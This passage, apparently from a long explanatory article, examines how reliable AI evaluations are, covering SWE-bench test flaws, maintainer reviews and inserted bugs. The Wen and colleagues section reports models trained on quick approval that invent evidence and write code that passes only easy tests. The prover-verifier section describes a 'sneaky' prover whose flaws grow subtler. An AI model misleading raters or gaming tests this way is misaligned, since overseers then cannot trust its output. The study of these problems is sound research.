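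Strict tests matter more as models improve. If correct patches always failed on those 82 problems, a model that failed 60% of the benchmark would have about a quarter of its failures caused by faulty tests. For a model that failed 20%, the share would be about four-fifths. The best score at the time was 80.9%, close to the maximum of 83.6% possible in that case. Some models did pass tests that they had little chance of passing honestly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on another such task, it recalled a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required. For these problems, a pass may be better evidence that the model saw the answer in training than that it can program.

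OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and retracted the advice later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents that could run the tests then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

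The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%). The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. The engineers' judgments weren't fully independent, because they could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion and before recording a verdict. They also saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who claims to have audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks somewhat lower, at 15% to 24%.

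Models have passed some of the 30% of public tasks that OpenAI calls broken. If they couldn't, the maximum score would be 70%, but the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tasks count as broken because they are too easy to pass, and on others models must have guessed or known the detail that the tests required.

### What a maintainer would accept

A patch can pass fair, thorough tests and still be unwelcome. Maintainers also want a change to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code, because other people will have to work on it later.

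METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on a small scale. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and the model's work passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, recorded their faults, and judged that none could go into the projects unchanged.

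| Fault | In the 11 patches that failed the tests | In the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about the main function but about almost nothing else. Even so, one of the four passing patches had a faulty main function that the tests missed, though four patches are too few to support the exact percentages. METR estimated that the passing patches would need 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the human authors took. The two projects have very high standards, so the gap is probably smaller for software that nobody expects to maintain for years.

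METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used maintainers as reviewers and covered many more patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. On average, the models' scores were 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

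METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the added assumption that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the corrected score would be 41%. The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. If the true rate were 55%, the same model would score 62%, and if it were 80%, the model would score 43%. Without any adjustment, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 34.9 percentage points.

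Maintainers have the authority to decide what goes into a project, but the 47 human patches show that judgments of the same code can differ between careful maintainers, or within one project over time. On average, the maintainers rated these patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was over the last improvements. The gap between tests and maintainers also varied, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the study can't separate the project's strictness from the reviewer's.

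The maintainers' verdicts weren't independent of the tests either. METR told them that the patches had passed, which may have made them look less hard for bugs. They couldn't run any tests themselves, because METR had restored the old state of each project and the automatic checks no longer worked. Even so, they rejected some patches because the main function was wrong or the change damaged other code. Many other rejections were over code quality problems, which METR thinks better instructions could largely fix. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human author can revise after comments.

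Maintainers also examined 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two studies counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, most of which may have been wrong anyway. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to almost 20%.

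### Bugs inserted on purpose

If tests and reviewers both make mistakes, measuring either one requires a fault whose existence doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. Researchers can insert one deliberately. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained to write critiques of code.

Contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to add subtle bugs and described each bug as though they had found it during a review. Other contractors, from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. McAleese and colleagues scored each critique by whether it mentioned the inserted bug.

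CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with some of the code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Like extended reviewers, the contractors had plenty of time and a way to run the code, but they still missed many bugs that were certainly there. Running a program reveals a bug only if the reviewer chooses inputs that trigger it, and 50 minutes may not be enough to think of them.

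Having a known bug also made scoring easier. Raters agreed far more often about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about which of two critiques was better.

Inserted bugs can only be used to measure what a reviewer missed, however. If the reviewer reports a different bug, somebody must judge whether it is real, because ChatGPT's original program may have had faults too. Raters judged that the models reported more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who used CriticGPT's comments fell in between, and they wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors who worked alone.

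The inserted bugs were also more severe and harder to spot than the mistakes models make naturally, partly because OpenAI asked contractors to check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs, but only ones that an earlier rater had already caught, so they were easier to spot than natural bugs in general. A developer would probably overestimate the share of bugs its raters miss if it tested them on the inserted bugs, and underestimate it if it used the natural ones.

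A smaller experiment used the tests as the answer key and did not let reviewers run any code. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and model critiques did not help significantly.

OpenAI also had contractors reconsider answers that a first rater had called "flawless" but in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem. Most of these answers were not about code. The contractors agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who had no critique marked "flawless" answers down as severely only 6% of the time. The critiques may have exposed real errors that two hurried raters would both miss, or they may have persuaded some raters to mark down good answers. The two explanations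 are hard to separate without a known bug.

Software testers have long used inserted bugs to measure tests as well as people. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of a correct solution and changes one detail in each, for instance "less than" to "less than or equal to". The share of faulty copies that the tests reject measures how good they are. Liu and colleagues used this measure, among others, to choose which tests to keep in their smaller suite. By 2026 OpenAI was also using AI agents to review tests, in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. The agents found fewer faults than the engineers, unlike in the comparison with contractors two years earlier. The two results aren't comparable in detail, because nobody had inserted faults into SWE-bench Pro and there was no answer key to show whether the engineers were more thorough or only stricter.

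### Tests against hours of reading

Tests and readers make different kinds of error, so a longer review doesn't simply do better what a test suite does quickly.

| Fault in the program or patch | Running the tests | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output on an input that the tests include | always caught | often missed, even with 50 minutes and execution access |
| Wrong output on any other input | missed | sometimes caught, as in the programs that Li and colleagues examined |
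| Right answers, but too slow on large inputs | caught only if a test is large enough | often visible from the method |
| Poor documentation or unreadable code | missed | usually caught, though reviewers disagree about how much it matters |
| No fault, but a different name from the one the tests expect | wrongly rejected | usually accepted |

A developer with a small budget should therefore run the tests first, because they cost almost nothing and catch errors that careful readers overlook. Reading the code is most useful for programs that pass. Reading a sample of failures, especially from strong models, can also show whether the tests are at fault.

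Reading and running code work best together when the reviewer uses one to guide the other. In one task from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's location began with those characters. That function would pass the obvious tests, opening a file inside the folder and refusing one in an unrelated folder. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer who isn't sure about the objection can create a file in "/safedir2" and run the function on it. The function will open the file, which proves the bug is real.

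Wen and colleagues' raters could write tests like this within their ten minutes, but thinking of "/safedir2" is the slow part, and a rater who doesn't know how such checks usually fail may never think of it. Many of the objections METR's maintainers raised can't be proved by a test, because no input can show, for example, that a function is badly named.

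## When outputs have been trained to win quick approval

The contractors who planted bugs for OpenAI meant them to be hard to find, but RLHF may make a model's mistakes hard to find without anyone intending it. Wrong answers earn little reward unless raters approve them, so noticeable mistakes should become rarer during training, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that raters miss. The gap between fast and slow verdicts would then depend on the model as well as the raters, and could grow with training.

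### How the mix of mistakes changes

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 with an obvious mistake and 40 with a subtle one. Hurried raters approve 20% of the answers with obvious mistakes and 75% of those with subtle ones, so they approve 42 of the 100. If training on those approvals shifts the mix to 20 obvious and 80 subtle mistakes, the same raters will approve 64, although they are as careful as before.

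Reviewers with an hour might approve only 5% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones. Their false approvals would rise from 11 to 17, and the gap between fast and slow reviewers would widen from 31 to 47. But if the subtle mistakes fooled slow reviewers as often as fast ones, 75% of the time, slow reviewers' false approvals would rise from 33 to 61, and the gap would shrink from 9 to 3. In that case, a developer who watched only the gap would think the fast ratings had improved, even though the answers had become harder for everyone to judge.

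Training also rewards right answers, since raters tend to approve those too. A model that can easily find the right answer gains little from a persuasive wrong one. If it can't find the right answer, it can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. How much the gap grows should therefore depend on whether the model has a fair chance of being right. This became the main point of dispute about the best-known experiment on this question.

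### Raters' errors before and after RLHF

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Wen and colleagues measured raters' errors before and after RLHF on two small, freely available models. Llama-2-7B learned the reading task by imitating answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' debates, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned the programming task by imitating correct solutions from APPS. For each reading question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

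The reading model then went through RLHF with two different reward models. One was trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected on whether an answer and its argument were right. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Arena.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in APPS, the ones the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63), and more strongly than the full test suite did (0.49).

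Human raters then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 reading raters had three minutes and could consult the passage. The ten programming raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to be accurate.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluation error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
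|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Khan and colleagues' verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while accuracy barely changed, so a developer who relied on these ratings would have mistaken higher approval for higher accuracy. In the first setting, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, more often than if they had guessed at random.

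The figures also show where the extra approvals went. In the Arena setting, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, as Wen and colleagues report. Approval minus accuracy equals false approvals minus false rejections, and the error rate is the sum of the two. Per 100 outputs, therefore:

change in false approvals = (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4) / 2 = 9.3

change in false rejections = (7.4 − 9.4 − 1.8) / 2 = −1.9

Raters approved 9.4 more outputs per 100 after training, and 9.3 of those were wrong. The same calculation for programming, assuming accuracy didn't change, gives about 14 more false approvals and no change in false rejections. In the first reading setting, it gives about 11 more false approvals and 5 more false rejections, so those raters hadn't simply become more lenient.

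Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rates on the two versions of the model and found that errors rose for 71% of raters in the first reading setting, 76% in the second and 90% in programming. This increase is too widespread for a few gullible raters to explain. The average increase is unlikely to be due to chance in the reading settings (p = 0.003 in both), but the evidence is weaker for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten raters.

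The raters also did not try less hard with the trained model's outputs. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds after the model was trained, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, but this is less informative because raters who always reach the limit record the same time however hard they concentrate.

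### What the raters missed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to its answer. The starting model also contradicted itself, in one case defending answer A at the beginning and answer B at the end, which the rater noticed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot.

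Some of the misleading evidence consisted of real quotations. One question asked whether the Belphins, who rule the Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly answered aliens and quoted the story. The rater of the starting model's answer objected that the quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained model quoted lines about an origin beyond the stars, and its rater accepted them as the evidence needed. A program that checks quotations against the story, like the one in Khan and colleagues' debates, would also have passed those lines.

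The trained programming model wrote fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make a program easier to follow, and used more branches and loops. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58% of the official tests, and the rater found the missing condition by reading the code. The trained model's program passed only 33%, but the rater struggled to follow the code and instead wrote three tests, all of which the program passed. If those tests had been drawn at random from the official suite, the program would have passed all three only about 3.5% of the time. The rater's tests must have been much easier than the official ones, and the reward had trained the model to pass easy tests.

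The trained model also left fewer of the clues that raters look for first. On a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the starting model's program had a line that could look up customers before the start of the queue, and the rater caught it at once. The trained model's program had no such line and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was also wrong. Wen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of deception is.

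A reliable automatic detector would reduce the need for slow review. Wen and colleagues tried one that examines a model's internal activity as it processes an answer. It had worked almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 99.3%, on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs. But it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

### What the answer key measured

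The error rates compare hurried verdicts with QuALITY's answer key or the APPS test suite. Nobody reviewed the model's arguments or programs at length, and this matters most for the reading task. The readers who made the key had never seen an argument for the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' raters read such an argument and also lacked time to read the whole passage, so either could have caused their errors. A reviewer who had an hour and read the same argument might still believe it.

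The key also covers only the choice between the two answers. If the model picked the right answer but defended it with an invented quotation, a reviewer who took the time to check the whole output might reject it, and that rejection would be scored as an error. A developer who cares whether chatbots invent quotations would agree with the reviewer.

No group of raters had a longer limit, so we can't tell from the study how many of the errors extra time would have prevented. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers agreed with most of the gold labels, but they weren't shown arguments that could mislead them. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to have both a fast group and a slow group rate outputs from before and after training. If the slow group's false positive rate rose much less than the fast group's, that would be direct evidence that training on quick approval widens the gap between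 quick and extended review.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained more models with the answer key or the full test suite as the reward, and raters judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. This supports the view that the flawed rewards, more than RLHF in general, made the wrong answers persuasive.

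The reading result in this control has another possible explanation. The answer key rewarded only the model's choice, not its explanation. The model's accuracy improved, but its approval did not increase as much, and raters often marked themselves as unsure. Since an unsure rating counts as a rejection, the model may have avoided some false approvals because its writing was unconvincing.

### Stories cut to a tenth

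Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reading model could rarely find the right answer because the training code cut each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to settle the question.

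The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in an appendix table of training data, but they don't discuss what the story's absence means. They also don't mention the shortened stories.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model in the original study already chose B 88.5% of the time. In that study, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, about what guessing between two options would give. The arguments that misled the raters were therefore mostly defending answers no more accurate than guesses.

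Chandna and colleagues then fixed the training for the Arena setting. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training for approval through RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the misleading behaviour in their reruns entirely to the missing text, which goes further than their evidence. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, and the pattern they call reward hacking was still absent. The missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but the hacking may have disappeared because of the newer model or the new prompts.

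Their definition of reward hacking also requires the reward to rise while accuracy falls. A model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at 50% wouldn't count, although raters would be approving more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' control raises another doubt, because accuracy on the reading task rose when the answer key was the reward. The control presumably used the same shortened stories, so it must have been possible to learn to answer more accurately. The answer options may contain hints, since Pang and colleagues' model beat guessing without seeing any of the story.

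The re-examination covered one of the three settings, and nobody showed the repaired model's answers to raters, so its remaining wrong answers could still be more convincing than before. If the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, raters would have approved about 20 wrong answers per 100 outputs instead of 24. Users would be better off, even though raters would be more likely to approve any given wrong answer.

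Chandna and colleagues also found problems in the programming setting. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, so missing information is a weaker explanation here than in the reading task.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

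The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to imitate weak supervision, in which people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. They pointed out that the judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't read the stories either. They defended shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the largest laboratories can. They also said the deception was unintended, since they had never instructed, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people.

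The comparison with debate only partly holds because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in those experiments had help that the reward models lacked, such as checked quotations. The team's argument about hurried people is stronger, since nobody can read a whole QuALITY passage in three minutes. A reward model that sees none of the story has the same kind of weakness in a more extreme form.

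The argument doesn't justify shortening the story for the model that answers the questions. Keeping the text from the model doesn't weaken supervision, but it removes the model's main honest way to earn approval. Developers who train a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them. Wen and colleagues describe the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline in their paper, but in their reply they call the study a model organism, which is a simplified system built to study a particular fault. The second description fits the reading experiments better.

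However this dispute is resolved, human raters with access to the whole passage approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong reading answers, compared with 41% to 47% before training. The faults in the training code help explain why the model wrote such persuasive wrong answers, but the raters still approved them. An error rate that developers measure on one model can therefore be far too low for the next, even with the same raters, questions and time limit.

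It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF produces outputs like these, or that the effect would be as large. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading outputs have already appeared in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that developers who use paid raters can tell from the study how often to expect this. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, but the reward there came from two easy tests instead of human ratings. That result shows what can happen when the training check is as shallow as the raters' check, and a developer could avoid this by using the full test suite in training.

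### The same people, before and after the outcome

A later experiment had people judge the same advice twice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) compared two shopping chatbots built from Llama-3-8B, another Meta model. They trained one on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the buyer's needs. A larger language model played the shopper and supplied both sets of training ratings.

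Two hundred people then shopped with one chatbot or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| The chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
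|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' early ratings are nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between a person's early rating and how well the purchase served them for the first chatbot (p = 0.47), but they did find one for the second (p = 0.0005). Training on early ratings seems to have made those ratings less useful as evidence.

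The second rating differs from extended review because the participants had received new information rather than more time. It is also closer to the truth than a second opinion would be, since whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. However, the human study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, and the training feedback came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how much training on hurried human ratings would widen the gap.

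*Machine Bullshit*, another 2025 study, found a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating of 5, an increase of 48%, but four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and empty rhetoric, became more common in a shopping test. The study doesn't compare those satisfaction ratings with slower human ratings.

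### Training outputs to be easier to check

Developers might also train a model to write outputs that hurried people can judge. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that a model trained only to get school maths problems right wrote solutions that people struggled to evaluate in limited time. The researchers then trained a second model, the verifier, to check solutions from "helpful" and "sneaky" versions of the first. Over successive rounds, human judges became more accurate on the helpful version's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky version's, whose flaws became subtler.

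The same raters can therefore become better or worse at judging a model's work, depending on what its training rewards. The helpful version was clearer but solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be right, a tradeoff the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The rewriting didn't reduce accuracy, but the researchers haven't yet tested it with human evaluators, so they don't know how much it would help a rater with three minutes.

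## How often slow review is itself wrong

Every error rate given so far depends on a slower verdict being right. For example, when a hurried reader's answer differed from QuALITY's gold label, the researchers counted the reader as wrong. To find out how often slow verdicts are wrong, researchers have repeated slow reviews with new people and audited expert-written answer keys. Their estimates range from about 3% of answers to more than 40%.

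### A second panel of untimed readers

The simplest way to check a slow verdict is to get another one. Pang and colleagues recruited a new panel of untimed readers, who matched the gold labels on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. In their sample of 367 questions, that is about six mismatches among roughly 200 easy questions and 18 among 160 hard ones. The labels are therefore less repeatable on the hard questions, which are the ones fast raters most often get wrong.

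The mismatches don't show which panel was wrong. If the new readers were right every time, 10.9% of the hard labels are wrong, but the labels could also all be right. If both panels were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was wrong on about 5.6% of the hard questions, because 0.944 × 0.944 is about 0.891, the share on which they agreed. These estimates leave out questions on which both panels chose the same wrong answer.

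Some questions may be in the hard half because their label is wrong. A hurried worker who answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, and if most workers answer it correctly, the question counts as hard.

A panel is also more consistent than one reviewer. The original untimed readers had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four options, that corresponds to two readers choosing the same answer on roughly 78% of questions, so a second reviewer would often dispute one person's verdict, even after an hour's review.

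The reference standard also covers only questions on which most slow readers agreed, because Pang and colleagues discarded the 11.6% of questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear. If the second panel's 93.5% agreement holds for all the remaining questions, a new panel would confirm the answers to about 83% of the questions that the writers produced. Developers still have to handle ambiguous questions from users, such as those the study discarded.

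Pang and colleagues' payment scheme may also have made the labels look more settled. Untimed readers earned a 50-cent bonus for each question where they matched the majority on both the answer and whether the question was clear. These bonuses made up more than half of their pay. A reader who thought the obvious answer was wrong, but expected others to choose it, would have earned more by choosing it too.

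### Debaters who had studied the story

The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment knew the stories better than an ordinary reader. They had searched the text over several rounds for evidence for one answer and against the other. After each debate they rated the official answer on a scale from 1 (definitely incorrect) through 3 (completely arguable) to 5 (definitely correct).

Raters gave a 3 (arguable) in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. Michael and colleagues assumed that each arguable answer had an even chance of being right, so arguable answers would lower a perfect judge's accuracy by about five points and wrong ones by up to three. They estimated that a perfect judge could reach about 92.5% accuracy at most.

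The debaters thought that 3% of the answers were wrong, which is surprising because Michael and colleagues had used only questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the official answer. Three readers who were each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, would all be wrong on one question in a thousand. If the debaters were right, the readers' mistakes weren't independent, and many people had misread the same passage in the same way or guessed what the writer intended.

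The debaters' ratings are opinions too, and half of the debaters had just argued against the official answer and may have partly convinced themselves that it was wrong. Michael and colleagues also note that the ceiling may be too low, because a debater who thought an answer was wrong could still have guessed that it was the intended one. Judges were told to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so a judge who understood how the writer thought could beat the ceiling. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Two judges exactly at the ceiling would do this about 6% of the time, but these two stand out only because they did best, so their record is weak evidence that the ceiling is too low.

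Faulty questions explain only some of the judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that 13% of the wrong debate verdicts involved a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong official answer. That is about three debates out of 154, so counting them as correct would raise the judges' accuracy by about two percentage points.

### Maths problems that experts had checked

FrontierMath is a collection of original maths problems that typically take a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed each one for mistakes and ambiguity. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the collection, also had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 of those problems.

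At the end of 2025, this still looked like a fair estimate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives an original error rate of 7% and reports known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems. Errors include fatal ambiguities in the wording and faults in the answer key or the program that checks answers.

Epoch then had AI systems help review the whole collection. By 11 May 2026 they had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Epoch expected human checks to confirm most of the flags. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the result a month later.

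| | Problems before the update | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If the audit is right and the earlier reviewers were looking for the same faults, they noticed only about one error in eight (they estimated an error rate of 5%, and the audit estimated 42%). Their sample was random, so the low estimate didn't come from checking the wrong problems, and they probably missed most of the errors. Someone who checks a solution may overlook a mistake in it, whereas someone who solves the problem from scratch would get a different answer.

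It is unclear from Epoch's notices whether mathematicians also re-examined the problems that the AI systems had not flagged. If they didn't, the 42% omits every error that the systems missed. Scores on the corrected version limit how many such errors can remain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4 correctly. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that a model has almost no chance of guessing, so a recorded answer that a model reaches is very probably right, unless the model and the problem's author made the same mistake. Barring shared mistakes, at most 13% of the recorded answers in Tiers 1–3 and 12% in Tier 4 could still be wrong.

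The errors had also affected Epoch's conclusions about AI. In the October 2025 analysis, at least one model had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch cautiously allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and judged that about 20% were probably out of reach of the models of the time. It also ran GPT-5 another hundred times on each of ten unsolved problems and got no correct answers, which would happen whether a problem was too hard or its answer key was wrong. The audit later found errors in 43% of the problems in these tiers, enough to account for every problem that the models had failed. The models had probably solved some of the faulty problems, since a model can guess what an ambiguous question means, so the audit doesn't prove that they could have solved every problem without errors.

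### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions written by subject experts across dozens of fields. The nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse then checked all 321 of its chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

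FutureHouse checked every question of this kind, so it didn't inflate the rate by choosing suspicious ones. But those questions make up only 13% of the exam, and the rate may differ in subjects such as mathematics, where the literature rarely contradicts an answer outright. A published paper can also be wrong, or describe conditions slightly different from those in the question.

The exam's developers responded with their own check of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the difference between 18% and 30% may therefore come from the rule for calling an answer wrong, but even 18% would matter to anyone who uses the exam as a reference.

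The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the developers didn't require them to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who wrote the answers had as much time as they wanted, but the reviewers who confirmed the answers worked much like the time-limited raters whom such answers are used to evaluate.

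Ríos traces the errors to how the developers chose questions. They wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of those and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Errors rise from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the exam. If the models could answer 90% of the sound questions, only 95 of those would remain, and errors would make up 34% of the exam.

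Selecting outputs because a rater or a model failed on them can also select for errors in the reference judgments. Examples include QuALITY's hard questions and the programming problems that OpenAI audited after its model kept failing them. A developer who studies how raters go wrong by collecting the outputs on which fast raters disagreed with the slow reviewer will also collect the reviewer's mistakes.

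### Checking only the disagreements

An easy way to test a reference is to ask a third person to judge the disputed cases. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) did this for systems that write answers with citations. Assessors trained by the US standards agency NIST read a sentence and the passage it cited, and recorded whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the same pairs. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label first on another 14.

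An independent person then carefully re-assessed 537 randomly chosen pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed.

| | Assessor worked from scratch | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor and GPT-4o agreed, all pairs | 56% | 72% |
| In disputes, the independent judge chose the assessor's label | 31% | 37% |
| In disputes, the independent judge chose GPT-4o's label | 51% | 52% |
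| In disputes, the independent judge chose neither label | 18% | 11% |

The assessors were trained for the task and had access to the source passages, which were only about 500 to 1,000 characters long and could be read in a minute. They still read carelessly. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had missed supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained no support, probably because they already believed the claim.

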